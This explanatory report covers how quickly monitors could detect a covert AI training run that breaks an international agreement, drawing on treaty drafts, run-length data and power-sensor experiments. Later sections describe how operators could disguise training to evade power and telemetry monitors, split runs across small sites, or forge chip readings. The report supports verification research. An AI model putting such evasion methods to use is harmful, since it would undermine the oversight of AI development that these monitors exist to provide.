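# How quickly a hidden AI training run could be detected

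## What has to be noticed, and which delays come before detection?

A covert training run is AI training that breaks an agreement and that its operator hides from the agreement's monitors. No international agreement limits AI training today, but researchers have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that detail how states could check on one another. All eight face a timing problem, because proof of cheating is less useful once the cheater has finished. Detection latency is the time from the start of a covert run until the monitors notice it. The detection window is the time during which they can still notice the run before it finishes.

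### Training runs and the limits on them

Training turns a large body of data into an AI model. Computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, in small steps until the model's outputs improve, and the result is stored as a file. Running the finished model to answer questions or do other work is called inference, and it uses the same kind of chips.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors for training, but that a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Analysts count these processors in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and a facility of roughly 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents. For 100,000 H100s, Scher and Thiergart (2025) give a draw of about 130 MW in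 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A large run also needs cooling equipment, fast links between the chips, and engineers to keep everything working, usually for weeks or months.

These physical needs explain why most proposals watch chips and largely leave aside data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons for focusing on chips: frontier training requires computing power, large installations are visible, a government can withhold chips from a user, and inspectors can count them. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

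A limit on training usually caps the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the ban. Among the four proposals that name a figure, the ban starts anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same chips at the same speed, a run takes a thousand times as long to reach the highest ceiling as the lowest, so monitors have correspondingly longer to notice it.

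Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. Under this rule, a hidden hall full of chips would be a violation even before anyone trained a model on them.

### How early is early enough

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for "early and reliable warning signs" in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Warning signs are early if they appear relatively quickly, before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI development, and reliable if they would very probably reveal a violation. They cite a 1946 discussion of the same idea in nuclear security by Barnard and Acheson.

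A detection method can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. A tamper-proof record that inspectors open once a year might be highly reliable but still reveal the run too late, while an employee who talks in the first week gives an early warning that no state could have counted on. The definition also sets no number of days, because "meaningful advantage" depends on what the forbidden model could do. The end of the run is still a natural marker, because the finished weights then exist as a file, about one terabyte for the largest open models, and Barnett argues that other states might never be able to verify that every copy had been deleted.

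A fixed deadline for detection can also become too late as computing power grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. A follower that cheats from the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, because it has more computing power by then. Detecting the cheating ten months after it begins would therefore be soon enough if the follower cheated from the first day, but too late if it had waited a year. These figures are from an illustrative scenario and are not a forecast, but the effect requires only that stocks of chips keep growing.

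### Where forbidden training could take place

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The monitoring side must establish that declared uses of large amounts of computing power obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. "Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. For declared uses, inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and then that the activity it describes is permitted. To rule out undeclared uses, they check that all computing time at the known data centres is accounted for and that no other stocks of chips exist.

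Three situations follow for someone trying to catch a covert run, and they pose quite different problems.

Forbidden training may take place at a declared site, a data centre that its owner has reported. The owner might describe the training as something harmless, leave it out of the declaration, or declare it openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks approval. Monitors know where the chips are but have to find out what they are doing. Because the same machines can run permitted inference, a busy data centre is not evidence of a violation.

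The difficulty with an undeclared site is finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They would not rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if deliberately concealed. If the agreement bans unreported stocks of chips, inspectors who find an undeclared site may finish sooner than they would at a declared one, because they can establish a violation without reconstructing any computation.

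The operator may also spread one run over many small sites that exchange data over a network. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container, so 10,000 of them could be split among a hundred sites that look like ordinary commercial premises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that no single one sees enough to report, and compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. A low limit on unmonitored chips per site makes it laborious to spread out a run. At 16 per site, 10,000 chips would need 625 sites.

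How well such training works is in dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it unclear whether training with little communication between sites can keep up with the frontier, but sees the trend as unfavourable to monitoring. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it will work with minimal loss of efficiency, to test whether verification would still be possible. They conclude that verification must then cover small data centres too. Barnett suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers help spot unusual data transfers, though a competent adversary might evade that detection.

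A violator can choose among these routes, and a rational one would take the route with the lowest chance of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part. Speed should be judged the same way, because sensors that recognise training within a day in every declared data centre do not help detect a run in an unreported building that takes a year to find. Baker and colleagues also note that a violator might combine some unaccounted-for computing time at a declared site with some hidden chips, keeping each part small.

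### Four delays

After a covert run starts, four things have to happen before monitors can say they have detected it. The run has to leave a trace, such as a change in power draw, an entry in a chip's log or a remark by an employee. Somebody has to collect the trace, or a device has to report it. Analysts then have to recognise it as an anomaly, meaning that it does not fit what the owner declared. Finally, they have to confirm that the anomaly comes from forbidden training rather than an innocent cause, such as a broken meter or a permitted job. The formal judgment that a state has broken the agreement may take longer still.

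The delay that dominates depends on the monitoring regime:

- On-site sensors, such as power meters and taps on the network cables, measure continuously in a known data centre, so most of the delay lies in analysis.
- Chip reporting relies on the chips to record and send information about their own location or use, and the reporting interval sets much of the wait.
- Inspections bring people into a site, where traces may have waited since the previous visit.
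- Satellite and energy monitoring looks from outside for buildings, cooling equipment, heat and electricity demand, and so depends on how conspicuous the site is.
- Intelligence alone works without the other side's permission, through informants, intercepted communications and records of trade and payments, and nobody can schedule its first useful trace.

Suppose a covert run lasts 90 days and leaves a trace after 5, and the chips report every 30 days. If the trace appears at a random moment between reports, the next report comes 15 days later on average. Analysts then need another 20 days to recognise the trace. The average latency before confirmation is 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 days, which leaves 50 days of the run. If confirmation takes another 30 days, the total rises to 70 days and only 20 remain.

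Delays add up only within a single detection channel. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can run several checks in parallel, searching for undeclared clusters while checking whether usage reports are accurate. If two channels could each reveal the same run, the overall delay is that of the faster one.

### Why an average misleads

The 40 days are an average, because the delay depends on when a trace appears between reports. A trace that appears just before a report leads to detection on day 25, and one that just misses a report leads to detection on day 55. A violator who knows the schedule can aim for the later date.

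The average is more misleading when reports can miss the run. Suppose each monthly report has an independent 50% chance of revealing it, and everything else stays the same. The table compares this case with one in which every report reveals the run. In both cases, confirmation again takes no time.

| | Every report reveals the run | Each report has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency | 40 days | 70 days |
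| Worst case | 55 days | no upper limit |
| Detected by day 30 | 17% | 8% |
| Detected by day 45 | 67% | 33% |
| Detected by day 60 | 100% | 54% |
| Detected by day 90 | 100% | 77% |

If detection takes 70 days on average, almost a quarter of 90-day runs would end unnoticed. Even this estimate is optimistic because it treats each report as an independent chance to detect the run. A violator who has found a way to deceive the reporting system once can probably do so every month, in which case further reports add little to the chance of detection.

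The mean time to detection can also make monitoring look less useful than it is. In one of Gan's examples, monitoring has a constant chance of about 3% a month of exposing a secret advance. The mean time to detection is about 31 months, far longer than a 12-month window, but the chance of detection within those 12 months is 32%. With the payoffs Gan chose for the illustration, that is just enough to make cheating unattractive. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring of this quality might deter a calculating rival but would fall well short of the reliability that Wasil and colleagues ask for. Judging a regime therefore requires the worst case and the probability of detection by a given day as well as the mean.

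### Traces before and after the run

The count of days starts when the run does, but evidence can appear months earlier. Someone has to construct or convert a building, connect the power and acquire the chips, and each of these steps can leave traces. If monitors notice the site before training starts, they have found only the capacity to train. Whether that is a violation depends on whether the agreement restricts chips and buildings or only training.

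Other evidence, including stored logs and the memories of staff, remains after the run ends and heat and power draw fall. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis later. Inspectors can also rerun parts of a declared computation to test whether it produces the claimed result, a check that Koopmanschap and Barten class among those that catch false declarations after the fact. Such records make a violation less likely to stay hidden for good, but they shorten detection latency only if somebody examines them during the run.

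## How long does a large training run last?

A training run lasts as long as its chips need to perform all the operations that go into the model:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training runs achieve only a share of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40% utilisation, so each H100 contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

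A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s performing 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With 500,000 chips, it would take 29 days. This run would be a little larger than Grok 3's, the largest known when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025, which they put at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Runs near a low legal limit are much shorter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute in the example. A run just over that limit takes 29 days with 1,000 chips and less than three days with 10,000. The draft sets a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

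| Training computation | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 83 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 58 days |

The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because training happens in steps and each step can start only when the previous one has finished. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a large model whose pre-training took 450,000 steps. In each step the chips processed a batch of 34 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and then adjusted the model's weights. Extra chips make each step faster, but only while the batch contains enough text to keep them all busy. A larger batch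 can keep more chips busy, but it can also make the model less accurate. In the team's small-scale tests, halving the batch lowered the model's error on the training text by about 3 to 5%, although the gain on fresh text was around 1% or less and disappeared in one test.

Utilisation also varies widely. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a much smaller model, reports 21% of peak speed for pre-training, 14% for a phase with longer texts and 8% for a later phase on fewer chips. At 21% instead of 40%, every duration in the table would nearly double. An inexperienced or improvising violator may well get less than 40%, which would give monitors more time.

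### Published run lengths

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists training times for notable models since 2010. Some runs on the list were almost the same size but lasted very different times. ByteDance's MegaScale run used 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and took 21 days, while Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and took 180 days. The size of a forbidden run is therefore a poor guide to its length unless one also knows how many chips the violator has.

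The largest runs vary less in length. Six on the list, from GPT-4 (published in March 2023) to Grok 3 (February 2025), exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six lasted between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took 90 days, compared with GPT-4's 95. By the formula, Grok 3's run would have needed about 110,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Developers used their growing stocks of chips to train bigger models and kept runs at about three months.

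These six runs are no longer recent, and the best-documented runs since then are smaller and mostly shorter. The table gives pre-training times and includes the two models from 2024 for comparison.

| Model | Published | Chips | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | up to about 16,000 H100s | 89 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | under 2 months |
| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | tens of thousands of accelerators | within 30 days |
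| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | up to 512 A100s | about 23 days |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 33 days |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 89 days despite repeated hardware interruptions. DeepSeek's figures come from its own technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters (weights) trained on more than 20 trillion tokens of text, more than the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model.

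Newer chips leave less time to detect a run. The American start-up Arcee AI trained Trinity Large in 33 days, at a cost it told The Decoder was about $20 million. Its chief technology officer told VentureBeat that the previous generation of Nvidia chips would probably have needed two to three months. Faster chips shorten a run just as additional chips do, but without requiring a larger building. Monitors who count chips without identifying the model will therefore overestimate how much time they have.

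### Will runs keep getting longer?

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Monitoring would become easier if runs kept getting longer, but Epoch AI expects this growth to stop.

The argument goes back to Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to choose when to start. Starting early leaves more time to train. Starting late means buying better chips for the same money. If T is the deadline, S the starting date and H(S) the computing speed a dollar buys on that date, the developer gets

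computation per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

Suppose H grows at a constant continuous rate of g per year. Waiting one more day to start raises the speed by a fraction g/365 but shortens the run, which lasts T − S years, by one day. These effects balance when T − S = 1/g, which is therefore the best length for the run. Anyone who trains for longer than this will lose to a rival who started later with better equipment.

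With Epoch's estimate for chips alone, g = 0.281, the best length is 3.6 years. Improvements in training algorithms also give a developer a reason to start later, because the method is usually fixed at the start. Including them adds 0.541 to the rate and shortens the best length to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow and the developer spends everything at the start, the best length falls to 6.5 months. In May 2026 Epoch added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run but cannot change the algorithm, which gives a best length of 10.2 months.

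Epoch's more recent calculation assumes faster algorithmic progress, at a factor of three a year, and chips that improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. These equal continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40 and give a run length of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

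The largest runs after 2023 fit the growth trend poorly. Had run lengths grown 1.4 times a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice its actual time. Much of the growth seems to have come earlier, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. However, six runs are a small sample, whereas Epoch fitted its trend to 38 models. The 2026 runs in the table do not resolve this, because none of them was among the largest of its time. Berg and Ho mention one contrary case, GPT-4.5, whose training took longer than expected. Nine months is best read as a ceiling on sensible commercial runs, and developers' actual runs have been closer to three to four months.

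That ceiling may not apply to a violator. It makes sense to keep runs short because chips and algorithms improve, but the draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms and control the supply of new chips. If only chips improved, the model of Sevilla and colleagues would again give a limit of 3.6 years. Someone with a fixed stock of hidden chips and no prospect of better ones would gain nothing by waiting and could train for as long as the run stayed secret. If the treaty worked as intended, the risk of discovery would therefore be the main reason to keep runs short.

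### What counts as the run

Published durations usually cover pre-training only. Scher and colleagues define a training run more broadly, as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Their definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, provided these update the parameters.

The phases after pre-training can add weeks. The K2 Team pre-trained its model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued with another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then took 13.3 days, with 8.6 days spent on learning from examples and 4.7 on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. These figures exclude the gaps between phases, when the team prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips.

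Failed attempts also lengthen the run. When training becomes unstable and the model's error suddenly jumps, engineers go back to a checkpoint and try again. During pre-training of its largest model, the K2 Team went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. The biggest setback was 4,217 steps, under 1% of the total. Near the end of the first phase, engineers resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before choosing an earlier one. Other teams have had less trouble. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* claims that its system was available 98.48% of the time without anyone repairing faults by hand.

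For detection, the relevant duration is the whole time that the chips are busy with the project, because they draw power and write logs even during work that is later discarded. Published numbers tend to understate this time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) states that its list of chip-hours covers only the steps that led to the released model, leaving out tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments.

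It is less clear how to count preparatory experiments. Before the main run, developers train many small models to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The K2 Team tried nine learning rates for each combination of model and batch size in its tests. Berg and Ho argue that such experiments and "derisking runs" take time that a developer cannot recover simply by using more chips, and they suspect that this partly explains GPT-4.5's delay.

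A violator could do much of this work legally by openly running tests below the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP before starting anything forbidden. Published recipes also reduce the need for tests. For example, the K2 Team has released its training code, logs, pre-training data and checkpoints from every stage. Experiments may therefore give monitors some early warning, but hardly any if the violator copies someone else's recipe.

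### Starting from an existing model

Developers can also take a much larger shortcut by starting from a released checkpoint and skipping pre-training altogether. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. The K2 Team's largest model has about 375 billion parameters but uses 23.6 billion of them for each token. Pre-training it on 15.1 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the draft treaty.

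Repeating that pre-training and the 1.9 trillion tokens that followed would take 1,000 H100s about 70 days at 40% utilisation. A violator who starts from the pre-trained checkpoint has to process only the 1.9 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The same chips would finish in about eight days, and 10,000 would finish in less than one. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, so the true times are somewhat longer.

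Scher and colleagues close part of this gap by counting any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The eight-day run would still be a violation, but monitors would have only about one-ninth of the time to detect it that they would have if the violator started from scratch.

Much useful work falls below even the lower limit. The Indic reasoning model needed about 53,000 chip-hours for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At 40% utilisation, that is about 8 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand chips could do it in a little over two days. The draft treaty would require approval for such a project, so doing it secretly would break the treaty, but there would be almost no time to detect the run.

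Reinforcement learning follows the formula less closely because the model has to carry out tasks before anyone can score them, so slow tasks delay the learning. But the work is easy to divide. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its model for five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, then merged the weights in a few minutes and kept most of the gains. A violator could presumably train such copies at five sites without a fast connection between them, transferring only the finished weights.

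### More chips or more time

For a given model, a violator can halve the length of the training run by doubling the number of chips, but using more chips makes the run easier to notice. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at peak speed. It calls a run that long unprecedented and possibly detectable. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years. At the same utilisation, the chips could reach the lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months, provided the model and the data structures needed to train it fit into their memory.

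Using more chips shortens a hidden training run, and it lowers the violator's total risk of detection if the daily risk rises more slowly than the number of chips. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitors have a 1% chance each day of noticing 1,000 hidden chips at work. Those chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total chance of detection would be 25%. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 2.9 days. The total chance would then be 8% if the daily chance were three times as high, 26% if it were ten times as high, and 64% if it were thirty times as high.

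At a declared site, a violator can probably lower the risk of detection by using more chips for a shorter time, because monitors already know about the building and its chips. An operator with many users could move 10,000 chips from inference to forbidden training for a long weekend and then move them back. Sevilla and colleagues see a similar incentive for developers who rent chips, since they do best to wait and then train very briefly on a large number of them. At an undeclared site, by contrast, each additional thousand chips needs power, cooling and a supplier, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates suggest that facilities become much easier to find as they approach 10,000 H100-equivalents. A patient violator there has reason to keep the cluster small and accept a longer run.

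The comparisons below use runs of 30 and 120 days. Thirty days is close to the pre-training times of LongCat-Flash and Trinity Large. It is also roughly how long 1,000 H100s take to cross the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or 480,000 take to reach 5 × 10²⁶. The six largest runs on Epoch's list took 89 to 104 days, and the 120-day figure adds about two weeks for post-training and some time for failures. In 120 days, about 120,000 H100s can perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 240 can perform 10²⁴.

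Runs can be longer or shorter than either figure. A violator with few chips may train for a year, which gives slow detection methods more time to work. Runs of a few days are harder for monitors to detect, and they are realistic when the legal limit is low and the violator has 10,000 chips or a good existing model to start from.

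## How fast can sensors in a known data centre recognise training?

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backwards through it to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

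The weight update is the most recognisable part of the training cycle, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). During the update, a chip probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next forward pass.

Large training runs have a further rhythm because thousands of chips work in step. They all compute, then all exchange results, and their power draw falls during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with a power drop of around 30%. Inference servers usually lack this rhythm because they handle requests that arrive at irregular times. However, servers that work through large batches of prompts can also settle into a regular cycle, so a rhythm is evidence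 of training but not proof.

### Experiments on real chips

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current during training, inference, idling and other work. He then fitted a statistical model only to the work that an operator might declare (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). The monitor raises an alarm when the current looks unlike any of these, so nobody has to define what training looks like or predict how a violator will train.

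For the main test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside declared inference on a single day. The monitor examined overlapping five-second windows that started one second apart, and raised an alarm once three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds from the first training step. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

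The alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing kept the alarm on almost continuously, and a run that discarded every weight update, and so trained nothing, also triggered it. The experiment used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a wider range of work on the same type of chip. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces. Of these, 930 showed ordinary activity from 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The other 680 showed disguised training. Their detector, a classifier, learned from labelled examples of training, inference and other work. On the ordinary traces, it was 97% accurate for models not among those examples. The probe took 10 million samples a second, but keeping only one in 256 hardly changed the result,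 so equipment that samples much more slowly might be enough.

Rahman and Tajdari detected training without a probe, using the power draw, temperature, memory use and a few other readings that Nvidia chips already report. They collected these readings once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as longer windows, and they conclude that a monitor could raise an alert within 15 seconds.

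The weak point of this method is that the operator controls the software that passes on the readings and could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this. The same assumption also matters for chips that report on themselves at intervals. Monitors can avoid the problem by using their own probe, but they have to install and guard it.

On this evidence, sensors can recognise undisguised training within seconds. Even a 10²⁴ FLOP run, which takes 2.9 days on 10,000 H100s, lasts more than 16,000 times as long as a 15-second detection delay. Disguise, the number of chips, and the reliability of the equipment could lengthen the delay.

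### What disguise does to detection

In each of these experiments, the researchers also disguised training the way an operator hiding it might. The table shows how often the detectors recognised the disguised training. None of the detectors had learned from examples of the disguise they were tested on.

| Experiment | Most disguises | Most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, current of one chip | at least 99.9% | at least 99.9% |
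| Gargiulo and Kulp, current of one chip | at least 99% | 48–88%, depending on the model |
| Rahman and Tajdari, the chip's own readings | at least 90% | 43% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | at least 95% | 27% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the last row counts five-minute windows of simulated data, while the others count windows or traces from real chips, lasting from a few seconds to a minute. Kimpson's perfect-looking row should also be read with caution, because his disguises were not designed to defeat his detector and did not include the type that worked best in the other two chip experiments.

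Disguises seem to work when the monitor has not seen them before. Rahman and Tajdari obtained their lowest detection rate, 43%, when they gave the evading side full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Detection returned to 100% after they added examples of the same tricks to the classifier's training data. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their weakest result to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during the weight update. Monitors can therefore improve with each trick, but only after they discover it, and a violator can rehearse in private on similar equipment.

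Disguise also has a price. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how many tokens per second the disguised training processed compared with normal training of the same model. Depending on the model and the disguise, the loss was between 28.1% and 69.3%. A run that loses a share s of its speed takes 1/(1 − s) times as long:

- at a loss of 28.1%, a 90-day run takes 90 ÷ 0.719 ≈ 125 days
- at a loss of 69.3%, it takes 90 ÷ 0.307 ≈ 293 days

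A 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days, and a 120-day run would take 167 to 391. The violator could keep the original schedule by using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, which is easier at a large declared site than at a hidden one because the chips are already there. Nobody has measured these losses on a cluster, only on single chips.

One disguise in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues lets the chips process as many tokens as before, but the model learns less from them. In small training runs, one version of this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, and another required 267% more. With those increases, a 90-day run on the same number of chips would take about 174 or 330 days. Careful tuning reduced the 93% figure only to 81%. The test model had 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed for a frontier model might be quite different.

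If penalties of this size hold at scale, hiding from the sensors gives every slower detection method more time. Inspectors might make another visit, or an employee might have a few more months to reveal the run.

### From one chip to a hundred thousand

If each of 100,000 chips triggered one false alarm every 8.8 hours, monitors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could not investigate these one by one, and a real alarm would be hard to find among them.

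Even this figure is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the test. Kimpson observed one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling and none in 0.475 hours of inference. The inference test was so short that its result is compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the fleet. But the true rate for a busy data centre could be far below 11,000 an hour. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of permitted work, it would also cast suspicion on about 3,000 out of 100,000 innocent chips at any moment.

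Monitors can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting until several chips trigger the alarm together or the same chip triggers it repeatedly.

Waiting for several chips to raise alarms together adds almost no delay. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, an average of 32 begin in any ten seconds. If the alarms are independent of each other, the number will hardly ever reach 50 and practically never reach 100. A training run that starts on 1,000 chips would add about 1,000 alarms within seconds, so a threshold of 100 would detect it and exclude nearly all false alarms. The method would work even at the pessimistic rate of 630,000 an hour. About 1,750 false alarms would then begin every ten seconds, give or take 40 or so, and another 1,000 would still stand out.

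A run on 50 chips would stay below the threshold of 100, but by the formula for run length it would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves plenty of time to wait for persistent alarms. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a chip has an 11% chance of raising at least one in any given hour, and about a 2 in 100 million chance of doing so in each of eight consecutive hours. Requiring alarms to persist for eight hours would therefore cut false alarms among 100,000 chips from 11,000 an hour to roughly one every three weeks, but it would delay detection by eight hours.

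Both calculations assume that false alarms are independent, which they often would not be in a real data centre. If the operator installs new software or starts serving a new model, thousands of chips may begin to look unfamiliar in the same second and remain so for weeks. Requiring alarms to agree and persist filters out random errors, but it makes false alarms with a shared innocent cause look more convincing. To rule out such causes, monitors need the operator to declare every change promptly, and somebody has to check those declarations.

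### One meter for the whole site

Monitors could put a fast power meter on the site's supply instead of fitting a probe to every chip. Training then becomes easier to recognise as the cluster grows. When 10,000 chips compute in step, their common rhythm is 10,000 times as strong as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only about a hundredfold. On a single A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the rhythm changed the power draw by only 0.4%.

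The team simulated a data centre in which either training or inference took up 90% of the power, with some smaller training jobs in the background. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the team used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. A meter taking two readings a second was enough. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from a single five-minute window.

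A 1% rate still produces about three false alarms a day at each site, because there are 288 five-minute windows in a day. The team therefore added a test that accumulates evidence from one window to the next and sounds an alarm only when the total becomes very improbable for permitted work. This cut false alarms to between one and two per thousand site-days. The price was a longer wait for the two most effective disguises:

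| Time since the start | Runs detected, disguise A | Runs detected, disguise B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | not needed | 87% |

Nearly all of the remaining 13% under disguise B would probably never be detected, because their windows looked so much like permitted work that the evidence did not build up on average. A longer run would give the meter more data without improving its chance of detecting them. For the other runs, a delay of hours is short compared with even the shortest runs in the comparison, which last about three days.

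These results come from a computer model. Its description of training is based on published measurements, but the team devised the description of inference themselves and had no recordings from a real facility to check it against. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid could also flatten the signal, so the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

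### Recognising training without knowing how much

A site that has declared only inference breaks its declaration as soon as it starts any training. Many sites will have permission for some training, though. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows small runs and would monitor medium-sized ones. A sensor that recognises training is of limited help at such sites, because it cannot distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one.

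In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same team, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, calculated how much hidden computation could escape an audit of total energy use. The energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On A100 chips, an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, and 116% in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster.

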